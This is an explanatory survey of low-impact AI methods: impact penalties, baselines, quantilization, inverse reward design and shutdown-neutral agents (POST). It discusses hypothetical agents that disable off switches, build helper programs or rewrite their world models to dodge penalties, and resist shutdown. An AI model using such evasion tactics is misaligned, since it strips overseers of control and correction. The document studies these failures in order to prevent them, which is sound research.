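In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) split the computation of an impact penalty into two choices. The designer chooses a baseline, which is the situation the agent compares with the actual one, and a measure of the difference between them. The designer must also choose the penalty's weight, λ.

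### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) made an early proposal of this kind in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their baseline is the world in which the AI never turns on. To give that world a probability above zero, they imagine that the AI's starting signal passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failing.

Their main difficulty is that every action rearranges atoms, and the differences spread over time. They therefore describe the world by a list of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and closing prices in Shanghai. Let X mean that the AI starts, and let v be one complete set of values for the list. One of their measures of impact is

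$$R=\max_v\,|P(v\mid X)-P(v\mid \text{not }X)|$$

The hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of these variables, even if nobody cares about them for their own sake. Because the formula compares probabilities, effects that the AI can't predict hardly count. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then decides a close election because there were apricots instead of biscuits.

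They also put an upper limit on the utility the AI can get from its task, and make it easy to get close to that limit. Otherwise the AI might accept a huge penalty in exchange for an even larger gain.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. An agent that uses it has a reason to prevent all change, including changes that people make. For example, if the laboratory's staff tried to thaw some samples for an experiment, the assistant would have a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

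An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The staff would have thawed the samples anyway, so the thawing doesn't count as impact. However, this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work, which is called offsetting. Suppose a storm trips the freezers' circuit breaker, the assistant gets 6 points for resetting it, and λ is 2. The samples would have spoiled without the assistant, so their survival counts as impact. If that impact is 0.2 every day, the assistant loses 0.4 points a day for as long as the samples last. It scores highest by resetting the breaker and then letting the samples spoil.

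To prevent this, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Saving the samples then counts as an impact only once, when the assistant resets the breaker, and spoiling them later would count as a new impact.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Just after the assistant cuts the power, the samples are still frozen. By the time they thaw, the power is off, so they would thaw even if the assistant did nothing further. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The assistant predicts what would follow if it took the action and then did nothing, and compares this with what would follow if it did nothing from the start.

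*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that this remedy is incomplete, using the example of an agent that has to leave a house to go to the store. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent loses points for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it later closes it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so closing the door gains the agent nothing. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the original inaction baseline because it would give the agent a reason to close the door.

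The same paper formally defines a penalty as creating an incentive to interfere if, when the agent has no task, some policy scores better than the default one. The paper proves that its own method, which runs the default policy from the beginning, creates no such incentive in deterministic environments. The proof doesn't cover offsetting, and the baseline that makes an agent close the door also makes the laboratory's assistant spoil the samples.

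In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at a time and compares each plan with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would then have a reason to undo its recent temporary effects, but not older ones that people may have come to rely on. This seems sensible, though the designer has to choose the length of the period, and the agent could still miss effects that appear after the period ends.

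All the inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is a reasonable standard. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. As Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018, the agent wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but it's hard to define such a default for every task.

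### Measuring lost options

An obvious measure of impact is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible action then gets the maximum penalty, so an agent that has to break one vase might as well break a hundred. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead measures how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x:

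$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi E\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. With γ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever getting there, while with γ below 1, slower routes count for less. If s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and there are |S| states in all, the impact is

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

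Suppose we describe the laboratory by whether the samples are intact, whether the heating works and whether the lights work, which gives eight states. If the assistant does nothing, it can still reach all eight. After a power cut that ruins the samples, it can never reach the four in which they are intact. With γ = 1, the impact is 4/8 = 0.5. Turning off the lights for a night has no impact, because the assistant can turn them on again. With γ slightly below 1, turning them off has a small impact, because undoing it takes time.

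Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, asks how well the agent could pursue various goals, rather than which states it could reach. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N, which needn't include the correct one. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect under R_i if it took action a and then pursued R_i as well as possible. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the agent's new reward is

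$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator removes the effect of the auxiliary rewards' arbitrary units. Suppose the laboratory's assistant has two auxiliary goals, running an experiment on the samples and having the building warm by 9 a.m., and could get a reward of 10 from each after doing nothing. If cutting the power reduces these rewards to 0 and 6, its impact is (10 + 4)/20 = 0.7. If lowering the thermostat reduces only the second reward, to 9, its impact is 0.05.

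The penalty is based on the idea that actions with large effects usually affect many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of goals may therefore remain able to pursue the right one, which would let the designers correct its objective later.

The penalty covers gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. If an agent will be switched off by tomorrow unless it disables the switch, disabling it leaves the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. However, penalizing gains also makes it harder for the agent to make improvements that people want.

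### Tests in small grid worlds

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in small grid worlds, training a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each penalty. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent should leave it alone. In another, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt and shouldn't put it back afterwards. In the third, it has to move a box without pushing it into a corner. With γ = 0.99, relative reachability gave these results:

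| World | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Took the sushi off the belt | Passed | Passed |
| Vase | Passed | Put the vase back | Passed |
| Box | Passed | Passed | Passed |

A penalty on the difficulty of returning to the baseline failed in the box world with every baseline, because it was the same for a box in a corner as for one the agent could still move. With γ = 1, relative reachability passed the vase test even with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it counted as no impact and the agent had nothing to offset.

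These results support the diagnosis of interference and offsetting better than they support using penalties in general. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the penalties caused the failures there. The researchers also chose the weight for each penalty and world by checking the agent's true performance, which a designer who doesn't know the objective couldn't do.

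Turner and colleagues used five worlds, each with one side effect the agent should avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. The main tests used 30 random auxiliary reward functions and λ = 0.67.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
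| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The same, penalizing only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The same, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
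| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Random goals worked surprisingly well. In the crate world, five random reward functions were enough, although none specifically rewarded leaving the crate alone. This suggests that the ability to pursue one goal is closely related to the ability to pursue others, at least in worlds this small.

The off-switch result is more fragile. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can collect 250 points. If it does nothing, it can still disable the switch on the next step and collect 249. An agent that compares only these two numbers measures an impact of 1 before scaling, instead of the 250 it would measure by comparing with an actual shutdown. The planning agents avoided this mistake because they had perfect models of the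 world and looked nine steps ahead. A real agent that predicted its shutdown badly might disable the switch.

### Larger worlds and language models

Grid worlds have a few dozen states, and exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. *SafeLife* is a much harder test. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced it in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) to measure progress on side effects, which they called a large and unsolved problem. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent gets points for growing gray cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Its reward ignores green cells, but a separate side-effect score measures how far they end up from where they would have been without the agent.

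Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation on four of these tasks with one auxiliary reward function. They let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each image the agent had seen into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning to predict how much of this reward it could get. It then trained for at least 3.9 million steps on the penalized reward, while λ rose to 0.1. The table compares it with an agent trained by the same method without a penalty.

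| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Grow gray cells, easy levels | Slightly higher | 28% as many |
| Grow gray cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% as many |
| Grow gray cells, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 111% as much | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, mostly without losing reward. This is impressive for a single auxiliary goal that nobody designed to protect green cells. But the benefit varied a lot with the randomly generated levels. In a separate set of runs on the easy levels, just over half the side effects remained under the same settings. Adding more auxiliary goals also made the results worse, unlike in the grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues don't have a good explanation.

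Another, cruder penalty counted the cells that differed from the start. On two of the tasks, an agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than one with attainable utility preservation, but earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually wandered around without earning any reward. The penalty included changes the agent hadn't caused, so it worked best in levels where little changed on its own.

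*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with a group of overseers and measures the difference between their scores for an action and for a cautious default. The method raises λ after each violation and lowers it after safe actions. In text-based adventure games, a language-model agent using this method committed ethical violations at roughly the rates its designers had set, while keeping much of its reward. Because the method becomes stricter only after a violation, it is better suited to frequent, minor harms than to a single catastrophe.

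### Choosing λ

A cautious designer might start with a very high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Overman and Bayati give a formula for the starting point. If a₀ is the default action, and every other action has an impact above zero, the agent takes a₀ whenever λ is at least

$$\max_{a\ne a_0}\frac{U(a)-U(a_0)}{I(a)}$$

provided this is positive. For the laboratory, the ratios are 4/0.5 = 8 for the thermostat, 6/1 = 6 for scheduling and 20/10 = 2 for the power cut. The assistant therefore does nothing when λ is 8 or more, and the first thing it does as λ falls is lower the thermostat.

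Armstrong and Levinstein warn that this procedure might not be safe. A designer could lower λ a million times without any result and then go straight past the safe range to something dangerous. In this example, that would happen if the power cut's measured impact were 2 instead of 10, because its ratio would then be 10, the highest of the three. The assistant would do nothing with λ above 10 and cut the power with any λ below 10, so no value of λ would make it lower the thermostat or schedule the heating. The procedure works here only if the power cut's impact is above 2.5.

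The experiments show that the useful range of λ can be narrow. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent couldn't pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled impact of reaching the goal was therefore 1 and its net reward was 1 − λ, so the agent never finished the task when λ was above 1. In *SafeLife*, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

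### Small steps and helpers

An agent might try to avoid a penalty by splitting a large change into small ones. This doesn't work if impacts add up, because ten steps with an impact of 1 receive the same total penalty as one step with an impact of 10. But it can work if the designer ignores impacts below some limit. An assistant that warms the freezers by one degree a night might never exceed the limit, but would still ruin the samples.

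Armstrong and Levinstein worry that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact even though none of them does alone. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but call this a patch for one problem rather than a general solution.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" also describes a way to use combined effects deliberately. Two AIs have to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, and each supplies one coordinate. Each evaluates its actions only for the case in which the other is off. In that case the laser will miss, so supplying a correct coordinate has little impact. Both therefore supply correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. This works only if neither AI can see that the other is on.

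An agent can also build a helper program that it doesn't control. Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve, so the program can become powerful without changing the measurement much. Suppose the laboratory's assistant writes a program that minimizes the energy bill but would stay out of the assistant's way if the assistant pursued one of its auxiliary goals. Starting the program barely changes the assistant's attainable utilities, because they are calculated as if the assistant were pursuing those goals. The assistant then does nothing, which has no impact under the stepwise baseline, while the program cuts the power.

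*Subagents and impact measures* finds that an agent can use helpers to become stronger than this kind of penalty would allow, but not weaker. A penalty on lost abilities can therefore still work when the agent uses helpers, though it doesn't discourage the agent from gaining power. Naiff and Goel add that a sufficiently powerful agent could do great damage while keeping its options open, and so avoid this penalty too. The helper could also be a person whom the agent persuades to act for it.

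A penalty based on the state of the world, such as one that uses Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, avoids the problem of helpers because it counts changes no matter who causes them. But it still relies on the agent's own predictions. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent could reduce its penalty by altering its model of the world to predict less impact, and they found little research on this.

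### Does measuring impact require human values?

People notice a disaster because it affects things they care about, so a measure of impact might need to depend on what those things are. Naiff and Goel repeat an example from Armstrong. Suppose an AI calculates that its actions will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If it measures impact by how much mass it moves, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that a useful measure has to reflect what people think is important.

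The success of random auxiliary goals is weaker evidence against this than it seems. Nobody told those agents what to value, but a random goal can depend only on what the agent's description of the world includes. If the laboratory's assistant doesn't represent the freezers' temperature or the samples' condition, neither relative reachability nor attainable utility preservation will measure the damage directly. The power cut's measured impact could then easily be too low for any λ to work.

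Including the samples doesn't determine how much weight they get. In the eight-state laboratory, permanently breaking the lights makes four states unreachable, the same number as ruining the samples. Relative reachability therefore gives both an impact of 0.5, though the staff could replace the lights and might never be able to replace the samples. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, but that would bring back part of the problem of learning values.

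Measuring impact may be an easier part of the problem. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more about what is important than about what is good. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a big event. When people disagree about an action's impact, a designer can use the highest estimate. The measure also needs to be accurate mainly for mild actions, because overestimating a drastic action's impact does little harm. With λ at 2, the laboratory's assistant schedules the heating whether the power cut's impact is measured as 9 or 9,000, and chooses wrongly only if the figure is below 8.

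This is an advantage over specifying a full utility function, because the designer only needs to know that losing the samples would be a major change, not whether it would be good or bad, or how bad. However, the designer still has to make sure that the measure registers the samples, which nobody had thought to mention.

### The penalty and the five objections

Impact penalties address the fourth objection, about damage to whatever the objective omits, more directly than the others. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the machine sacrifices omitted attributes because this frees resources without lowering its score. With a penalty, it loses points for every change that the impact measure detects, so it stops when further gains on the proxy would be smaller than the added penalty.

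But the penalty only discourages the assistant from causing damage and doesn't make it protect anything. If a freezer breaks down by itself, the stepwise baseline gives the assistant no reason to repair it, and the repair may even count as an impact. The objective is therefore still wrong, as in the first objection, though a mild action leaves more opportunity to correct it.

The second objection still applies almost in full, because the agent still takes whichever option scores highest. With the faulty meter that scores the power cut at 100, the assistant cuts the power for any λ below 10 and does nothing for any λ above 10. The same meter made no difference to the quantilizer. An error in the impact measure can be just as harmful as one in the proxy, since a strong optimizer will look for actions whose impact the measure underestimates. Armstrong and Levinstein's limit on the task's utility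 would help with the faulty meter but not with errors in the impact measure.

The evidence that an impact penalty reduces resistance to correction is mixed. When λ is 2, the laboratory's assistant has no reason to disable the alarm, because it wouldn't cut the power anyway. When λ is 1, cutting the power beats scheduling by 5 points, so the assistant disables the alarm if doing so loses fewer than 5 points, including the penalty for disabling it. Attainable utility preservation also directly discourages an agent from gaining the kind of power that the theorem on power-seeking is about. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) presents it as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not as a reliable way to stop agents from seeking power, and the problem of helpers supports that caution.

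Because the agent still maximizes, a designer can combine the penalty with uncertainty about the objective without removing the agent's reason to ask. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.2 to the samples mattering, λ is 1, and asking the manager has no impact but loses 1 point. Without asking, its best option is scheduling, worth 5.8 − 1 = 4.8. Asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 7.8, so the assistant asks. If λ is 2, it would schedule regardless of the manager's answer, so it doesn't ask. The samples are safe, but if they don't matter, the laboratory never finds out that it could have saved 20 points.

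The penalty makes the problem slightly worse for people who object to a single utility function, because it adds another exchange rate, λ, between the energy bill and every other change in the building. The biologist who wouldn't put a price on the samples has no more reason to accept λ.

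## Averaging, guarding against the worst case, or leaving options unranked

An agent that is unsure of its objective doesn't have to average. The laboratory's assistant could keep its two candidate utility functions, and its probability of 0.2 that the samples matter, and still use another rule to choose among its four options. Here is what five rules recommend, depending on whether the assistant has to act at once or can ask the manager at a loss of 1 point:

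| Rule | If it must act at once | If it can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Cut the power | Ask |
| Best worst case (maximin) | Schedule | Schedule |
| Highest average minus half the standard deviation | Schedule | Ask |
| Smallest maximum regret | Schedule | Ask |
| Unanimity among the candidates | Schedule or cut the power | Schedule, cut the power or ask |

Averaging is ordinary expected utility maximization. Under maximin, the assistant schedules without asking, as before. Since maximin ignores probabilities, the assistant would still schedule if the chance that the samples matter were one in a million. The designer therefore has to be careful about which hypotheses to include, because a single far-fetched hypothesis on which scheduling is worth −50 would make the assistant switch back to the thermostat.

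A milder rule subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation, which measures how much an option's value varies across the candidates. The standard deviation is 20 for the power cut, 0.4 for scheduling and 6 for asking. Any multiple above about 0.21 stops the assistant from cutting the power unasked, and the assistant still asks at any multiple below about 1.8. But above 2, it would refuse even a free answer, although the answer can't leave it worse off under either hypothesis. Neth had warned that risk-sensitive agents can refuse free information.

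Regret is how much less an option yields than the best option would have yielded under the same hypothesis. The maximum regret is 14 points for scheduling, 35 for the power cut and 1 for asking. So an agent that guards against the worst case can still want to learn, if it measures the worst case by regret. But regret depends on the best option available, so adding an option that the agent doesn't take can change its choice among the others.

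Under the unanimity rule, the assistant prefers one option to another only if no candidate ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Scheduling beats the thermostat, which beats doing nothing. The power cut is better than all three if only the bill matters and worse than all three if the samples matter, so the rule doesn't rank it against any of them. An answer that loses no points would beat every option, but one that loses 1 point is unranked against both scheduling and the power cut.

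### Quantilizing as worst-case reasoning

Taylor showed that quantilizing also guards against the worst case. An action's true utility is its proxy value U(a) minus its hidden cost c(a), which again is never negative. The designer knows only that this cost averages at most k under the base distribution γ. Every cost function that fits gives a candidate for the true utility function, and the designer assigns no probabilities to the candidates.

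The agent now chooses a probability p(a) for each action so as to do as well as possible under the worst candidate. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on one action. That action can then cost as much as k/γ(a), and the agent takes it with probability p(a). Its guaranteed result is therefore

$$E_p[U]-k\,\max_a\frac{p(a)}{\gamma(a)}$$

By Taylor's optimality theorem, the best choice is then a quantilizer with some value of q. The agent should act only if the guaranteed result is above 0. Randomizing helps because an agent that always takes the same rare action risks all the harm that action could cause.

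In the laboratory, the staff lower the thermostat on 30% of nights and cut the power on 1%. If k is 0.69, the thermostat can have a hidden cost of at most 2.3, while the power cut could have one of 69. The size of k also determines how strongly the assistant should optimize:

| Average hidden cost of the staff's behavior, k | Best q | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | 0.01 | Always cuts the power |
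| 0.14 to 0.54 | 0.2 | Cuts the power 5% of the time, otherwise schedules |
| 0.54 to 2.54 | 0.5 | Cuts the power 2% of the time, otherwise schedules or lowers the thermostat |
| Above 2.54 | None | Doesn't act |

A quantilizer is therefore maximin over a very large set of candidate objectives. The base distribution limits how pessimistic those candidates can be, which makes a quantilizer less timid than maximin over every conceivable objective. Krakovna and colleagues, who also describe quantilization as a method based on uncertainty, object that it doesn't consistently remove the incentive for side effects, because the agent still sometimes samples harmful actions.

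### The stated reward as evidence

A designer who wants an agent to be unsure of its objective needs a source for the candidate objectives and their probabilities. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the reward function the designer wrote, treating it as evidence about what the designer wants and interpreting it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

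They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the training environment. Let w̃ be the stated reward's weights on various features, w a candidate for the true weights, and M̃ the training environment. The probability of the stated reward is then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w,\tilde M)\propto\exp\!\big(\beta\,E[w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\tilde w,\tilde M]\big)$$

Here φ(ξ) lists the features of a path ξ through the environment, so the expectation is the true reward that an agent following w̃ would earn in training. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate w.

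Suppose the laboratory's designer wrote the bill-only objective while testing the assistant in a building with no freezers. An objective that included the samples would have led to the same behavior there, so the designer's choice is no evidence about whether the samples matter, and the probability that they do stays at 0.2. If the test building had contained full freezers, a designer who cared about the samples would have been very unlikely to write an objective that led to a score of −30. With β at 0.1 and only these two objectives to choose from, the probability that the samples matter falls to about 0.01.

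The assistant has learned that it can't trust the stated objective about freezers, but if it averages, it will still cut the power. To avoid such results, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their agent draw a set of weights from its beliefs and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. This is less extreme than maximin over everything the agent considers possible, because sampling usually leaves out very improbable hypotheses. With ten draws, the assistant would have about an 89% chance of including the hypothesis that the freezer samples matter.

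They compared two versions of this rule. One finds the worst weights for the whole path, and the other does so separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more conservative and was much more reliable. They suggest it was more reliable because, for each type of terrain, it needs only one sample that is pessimistic about that type, whereas the whole-path version needs a single sample that is pessimistic about every type at once.

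Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, which averaging does not. In the laboratory's table, doing nothing is worth 0 under both candidates. Suppose the designer instead set the power cut to 0 under both, by subtracting 20 from every entry in the first column and adding 30 to every entry in the second. Each candidate still ranks the options in the same order, with the same gaps. But scheduling is now worth −14 in its worst case and the power cut is worth 0, so an assistant following maximin cuts the power.

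The reference point acts as a default that the agent leaves only for an option that scores higher under every candidate objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by giving a value of 0 to the average features the agent would have encountered in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For the laboratory, doing nothing is a sensible default because the staff often do nothing, but it would be a poor default for a system that runs the freezers.

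#### Tests with unexpected lava

In the experiments, a robot on a grid should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, so the stated reward leaves lava out. The test maps are 5% lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered it.

In the simplest version, the robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behavior in training, so the robot remains unsure of that weight and plans around the lava. In another version, two sensors agree about every terrain in training, but one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. A robot that follows the stated reward literally may head for the lava, while the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors recognize.

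Two harder versions replace the terrain labels with 50 numbers for each square, and the robot has no feature for lava. When the designer fitted the reward directly to these numbers, the method worked about as well as in the simple versions. When the designer first trained a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and targets, every method did worse, because the classifier could mistake a lava square for the target. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one.

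These results address the first objection directly, because the robot avoided something important that the designer had left out. But the candidate rewards were all weighted sums of features, and one of them had to be close to the truth. The method also assumes that designers make a simple kind of random mistake, while real designers may make systematic ones. And it makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. Strict maximin would discourage such questions, so the designer would need another rule for when the robot should ask.

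### Deriving low impact from uncertainty

An agent that avoids whatever its stated reward might omit will tend to have a low impact, even without an explicit penalty for change. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses inverse reward design to implement impact avoidance in this way. Two other approaches also derive caution from uncertainty, while still averaging over the possible objectives.

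*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have usually arranged a robot's surroundings to suit themselves. If somebody has been walking around a room and a fragile vase in the middle is still intact, they were probably taking care not to break it. The method takes into account all the ways the person could have acted before the robot arrived, and finds the reward function that makes the present state most probable. It then adds this reward to the stated one.

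The laboratory's freezers provide the same kind of evidence. They use a lot of electricity, so people who cared only about the bill would probably have switched them off. Suppose the freezers would still be running with probability 0.95 if the samples matter and 0.3 if they don't. Finding them running raises the probability that the samples matter from 0.2 to about 0.44. At that probability, cutting the power has an average value of about −2, so an ordinary expected utility maximizer schedules the heating instead. The assistant makes this choice even if nobody has mentioned the samples, penalized change or made it averse to risk.

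Shah and colleagues compared their method with an agent that follows the stated reward and with two impact penalties, on five small tasks:

| Task | Stated reward only | Penalty for any deviation | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Leave a moving toy train alone | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
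| Collect apples without instructions | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, without instructions | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Avoid a vase far from where the person walked | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The battery task shows why it helps to know what people want as well as what changed. Using a battery is irreversible, so the penalties discourage it. But the robot sees that one battery is already missing and the train is running, and infers that the person is willing to use batteries to keep the train going.

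The failure with the distant vase is just as informative. The person would never have gone near that vase, so its being intact says nothing about whether they cared. In the same way, the laboratory's assistant would learn nothing from the good condition of equipment that the staff had no way to damage. (The robot failed this test when it knew exactly where the person had started. If it didn't know, it would also consider starting points from which the person might have broken the vase.)

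Shah and colleagues gave their robot hand-written features and a perfect model of how its world works, assumptions they describe as unrealistic. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned models. In simulated robots, their method reproduced a skill after seeing a single state from an expert's performance. However, such a state contains much clearer evidence of a goal than an ordinary building does.

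#### Unknown future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues derive caution from uncertainty about the future. They reason that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for being able to perform a future task that it doesn't yet know. At the end of its present task, this reward is

$$\beta\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s)$$

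F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, V_i(s) is how well the agent could perform it from the present state s, and β now stands for the importance of future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues assume one possible task for each state of the world, which is to reach that state, and treat all these tasks as equally likely.

In the eight-state version of the laboratory, the assistant can still reach every state after scheduling the heating, so the extra reward is β. After a power cut that ruins the samples, it can reach only half of the states, so the extra reward is β/2. The power cut scores 14 points higher than scheduling on the proxy, so the assistant schedules the heating if β is above 28.

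This is still an average over possible objectives, but it makes the agent cautious. The averaging result doesn't apply because the agent will learn its next task before performing it. Keeping options open is valuable to an agent that expects to learn what they will be useful for. The laboratory's assistant had no such expectation when it cut the power at once.

By itself, this reward would also make the agent interfere, for example by taking the hungry person's sushi in case a future task involves it. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by counting a future task only to the extent that the agent could also have performed it after following a default policy. In deterministic environments, the modified reward gives the agent the same incentives as the relative reachability penalty. This derivation provides a justification for that penalty, which had seemed rather ad hoc, and shows what its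 weight means.

In tests on small grids, the exact version with a default policy avoided every side effect and left the sushi alone. But it ran out of memory on a puzzle where collecting coins could trap three boxes. On that puzzle, an approximate version with a neural network caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

### Shutdown theorems and incomplete preferences

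Agents that average remain expected utility maximizers, so they may still resist shutdown once they expect to learn nothing more. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved theorems about when this happens, and Thorstad (2026) sets out one of them in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent faces a shutdown button that somebody may press, and it can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. It will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press.

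Suppose an expected utility maximizer assigns utility U to continuing to run and P to shutting down. If it can reduce the probability of being shut down from g to f, doing so raises its expected utility by (g − f)(U − P). For example, suppose the laboratory's staff will shut the assistant down with probability 0.5, and the assistant could reduce that to 0.1. If continuing is worth 6 points more than shutting down, interfering raises its expected utility by 2.4 points.

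Thornley's theorem assumes six conditions that are weaker than expected utility maximization, including transitivity and the condition that the agent doesn't care whether anybody has tampered with the button, except for the effects. A second theorem shows that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one of the two outcomes, so it will often have a reason to interfere.

A designer could make the agent indifferent between shutting down and continuing by giving them exactly equal value, but then one extra point for continuing would be enough to make it resist shutdown. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent should have no preference between the two and that small improvements to either shouldn't create one. This departs from expected utility because it requires incomplete preferences.

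The proposal is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a complete course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown. Suppose the assistant could run for one night and save 4 points, run for one night and save 6, or run for thirty nights and save 180. It prefers saving 6 points in one night to saving 4, but ranks neither against the thirty-night option. This lack of ranking can't be indifference, because if the assistant were indifferent between each one-night option and the thirty-night one, it would also have to be indifferent between saving 4 and saving 6.

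Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST and some further conditions make an agent neutral about when it shuts down. Roughly, the agent won't give up anything to shift probability from one trajectory length to another. Suppose the assistant saves 6 points a night and is equally likely to run for one night or thirty. It can also give up 1 point to interfere with the shutdown button and guarantee thirty nights. An expected utility maximizer interferes, because that raises its expected total from 93 points to 179. A neutral assistant compares the two plans separately for each length. Interfering leaves it with 5 points instead of 6 over one night and 179 instead of 180 over thirty, so it leaves the button alone.

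This resembles the unanimity rule, with possible shutdown times in place of candidate utility functions. It is also compatible with Russell's proposal, because an agent could compare trajectories of the same length by averaging over the candidate utility functions. Such an agent would still have a reason to ask what people want, but it would accept shutdown even if it had nothing more to learn from them.

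### Training neutral agents

Thornley and colleagues train for POST with a reward they call DReST, which shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. The agent earns most by varying the length at random and doing as well as possible within each length. They measure neutrality by

$$-\sum_{l}P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two available lengths, this is 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one and 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the fraction of the achievable reward that the agent collects at each length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

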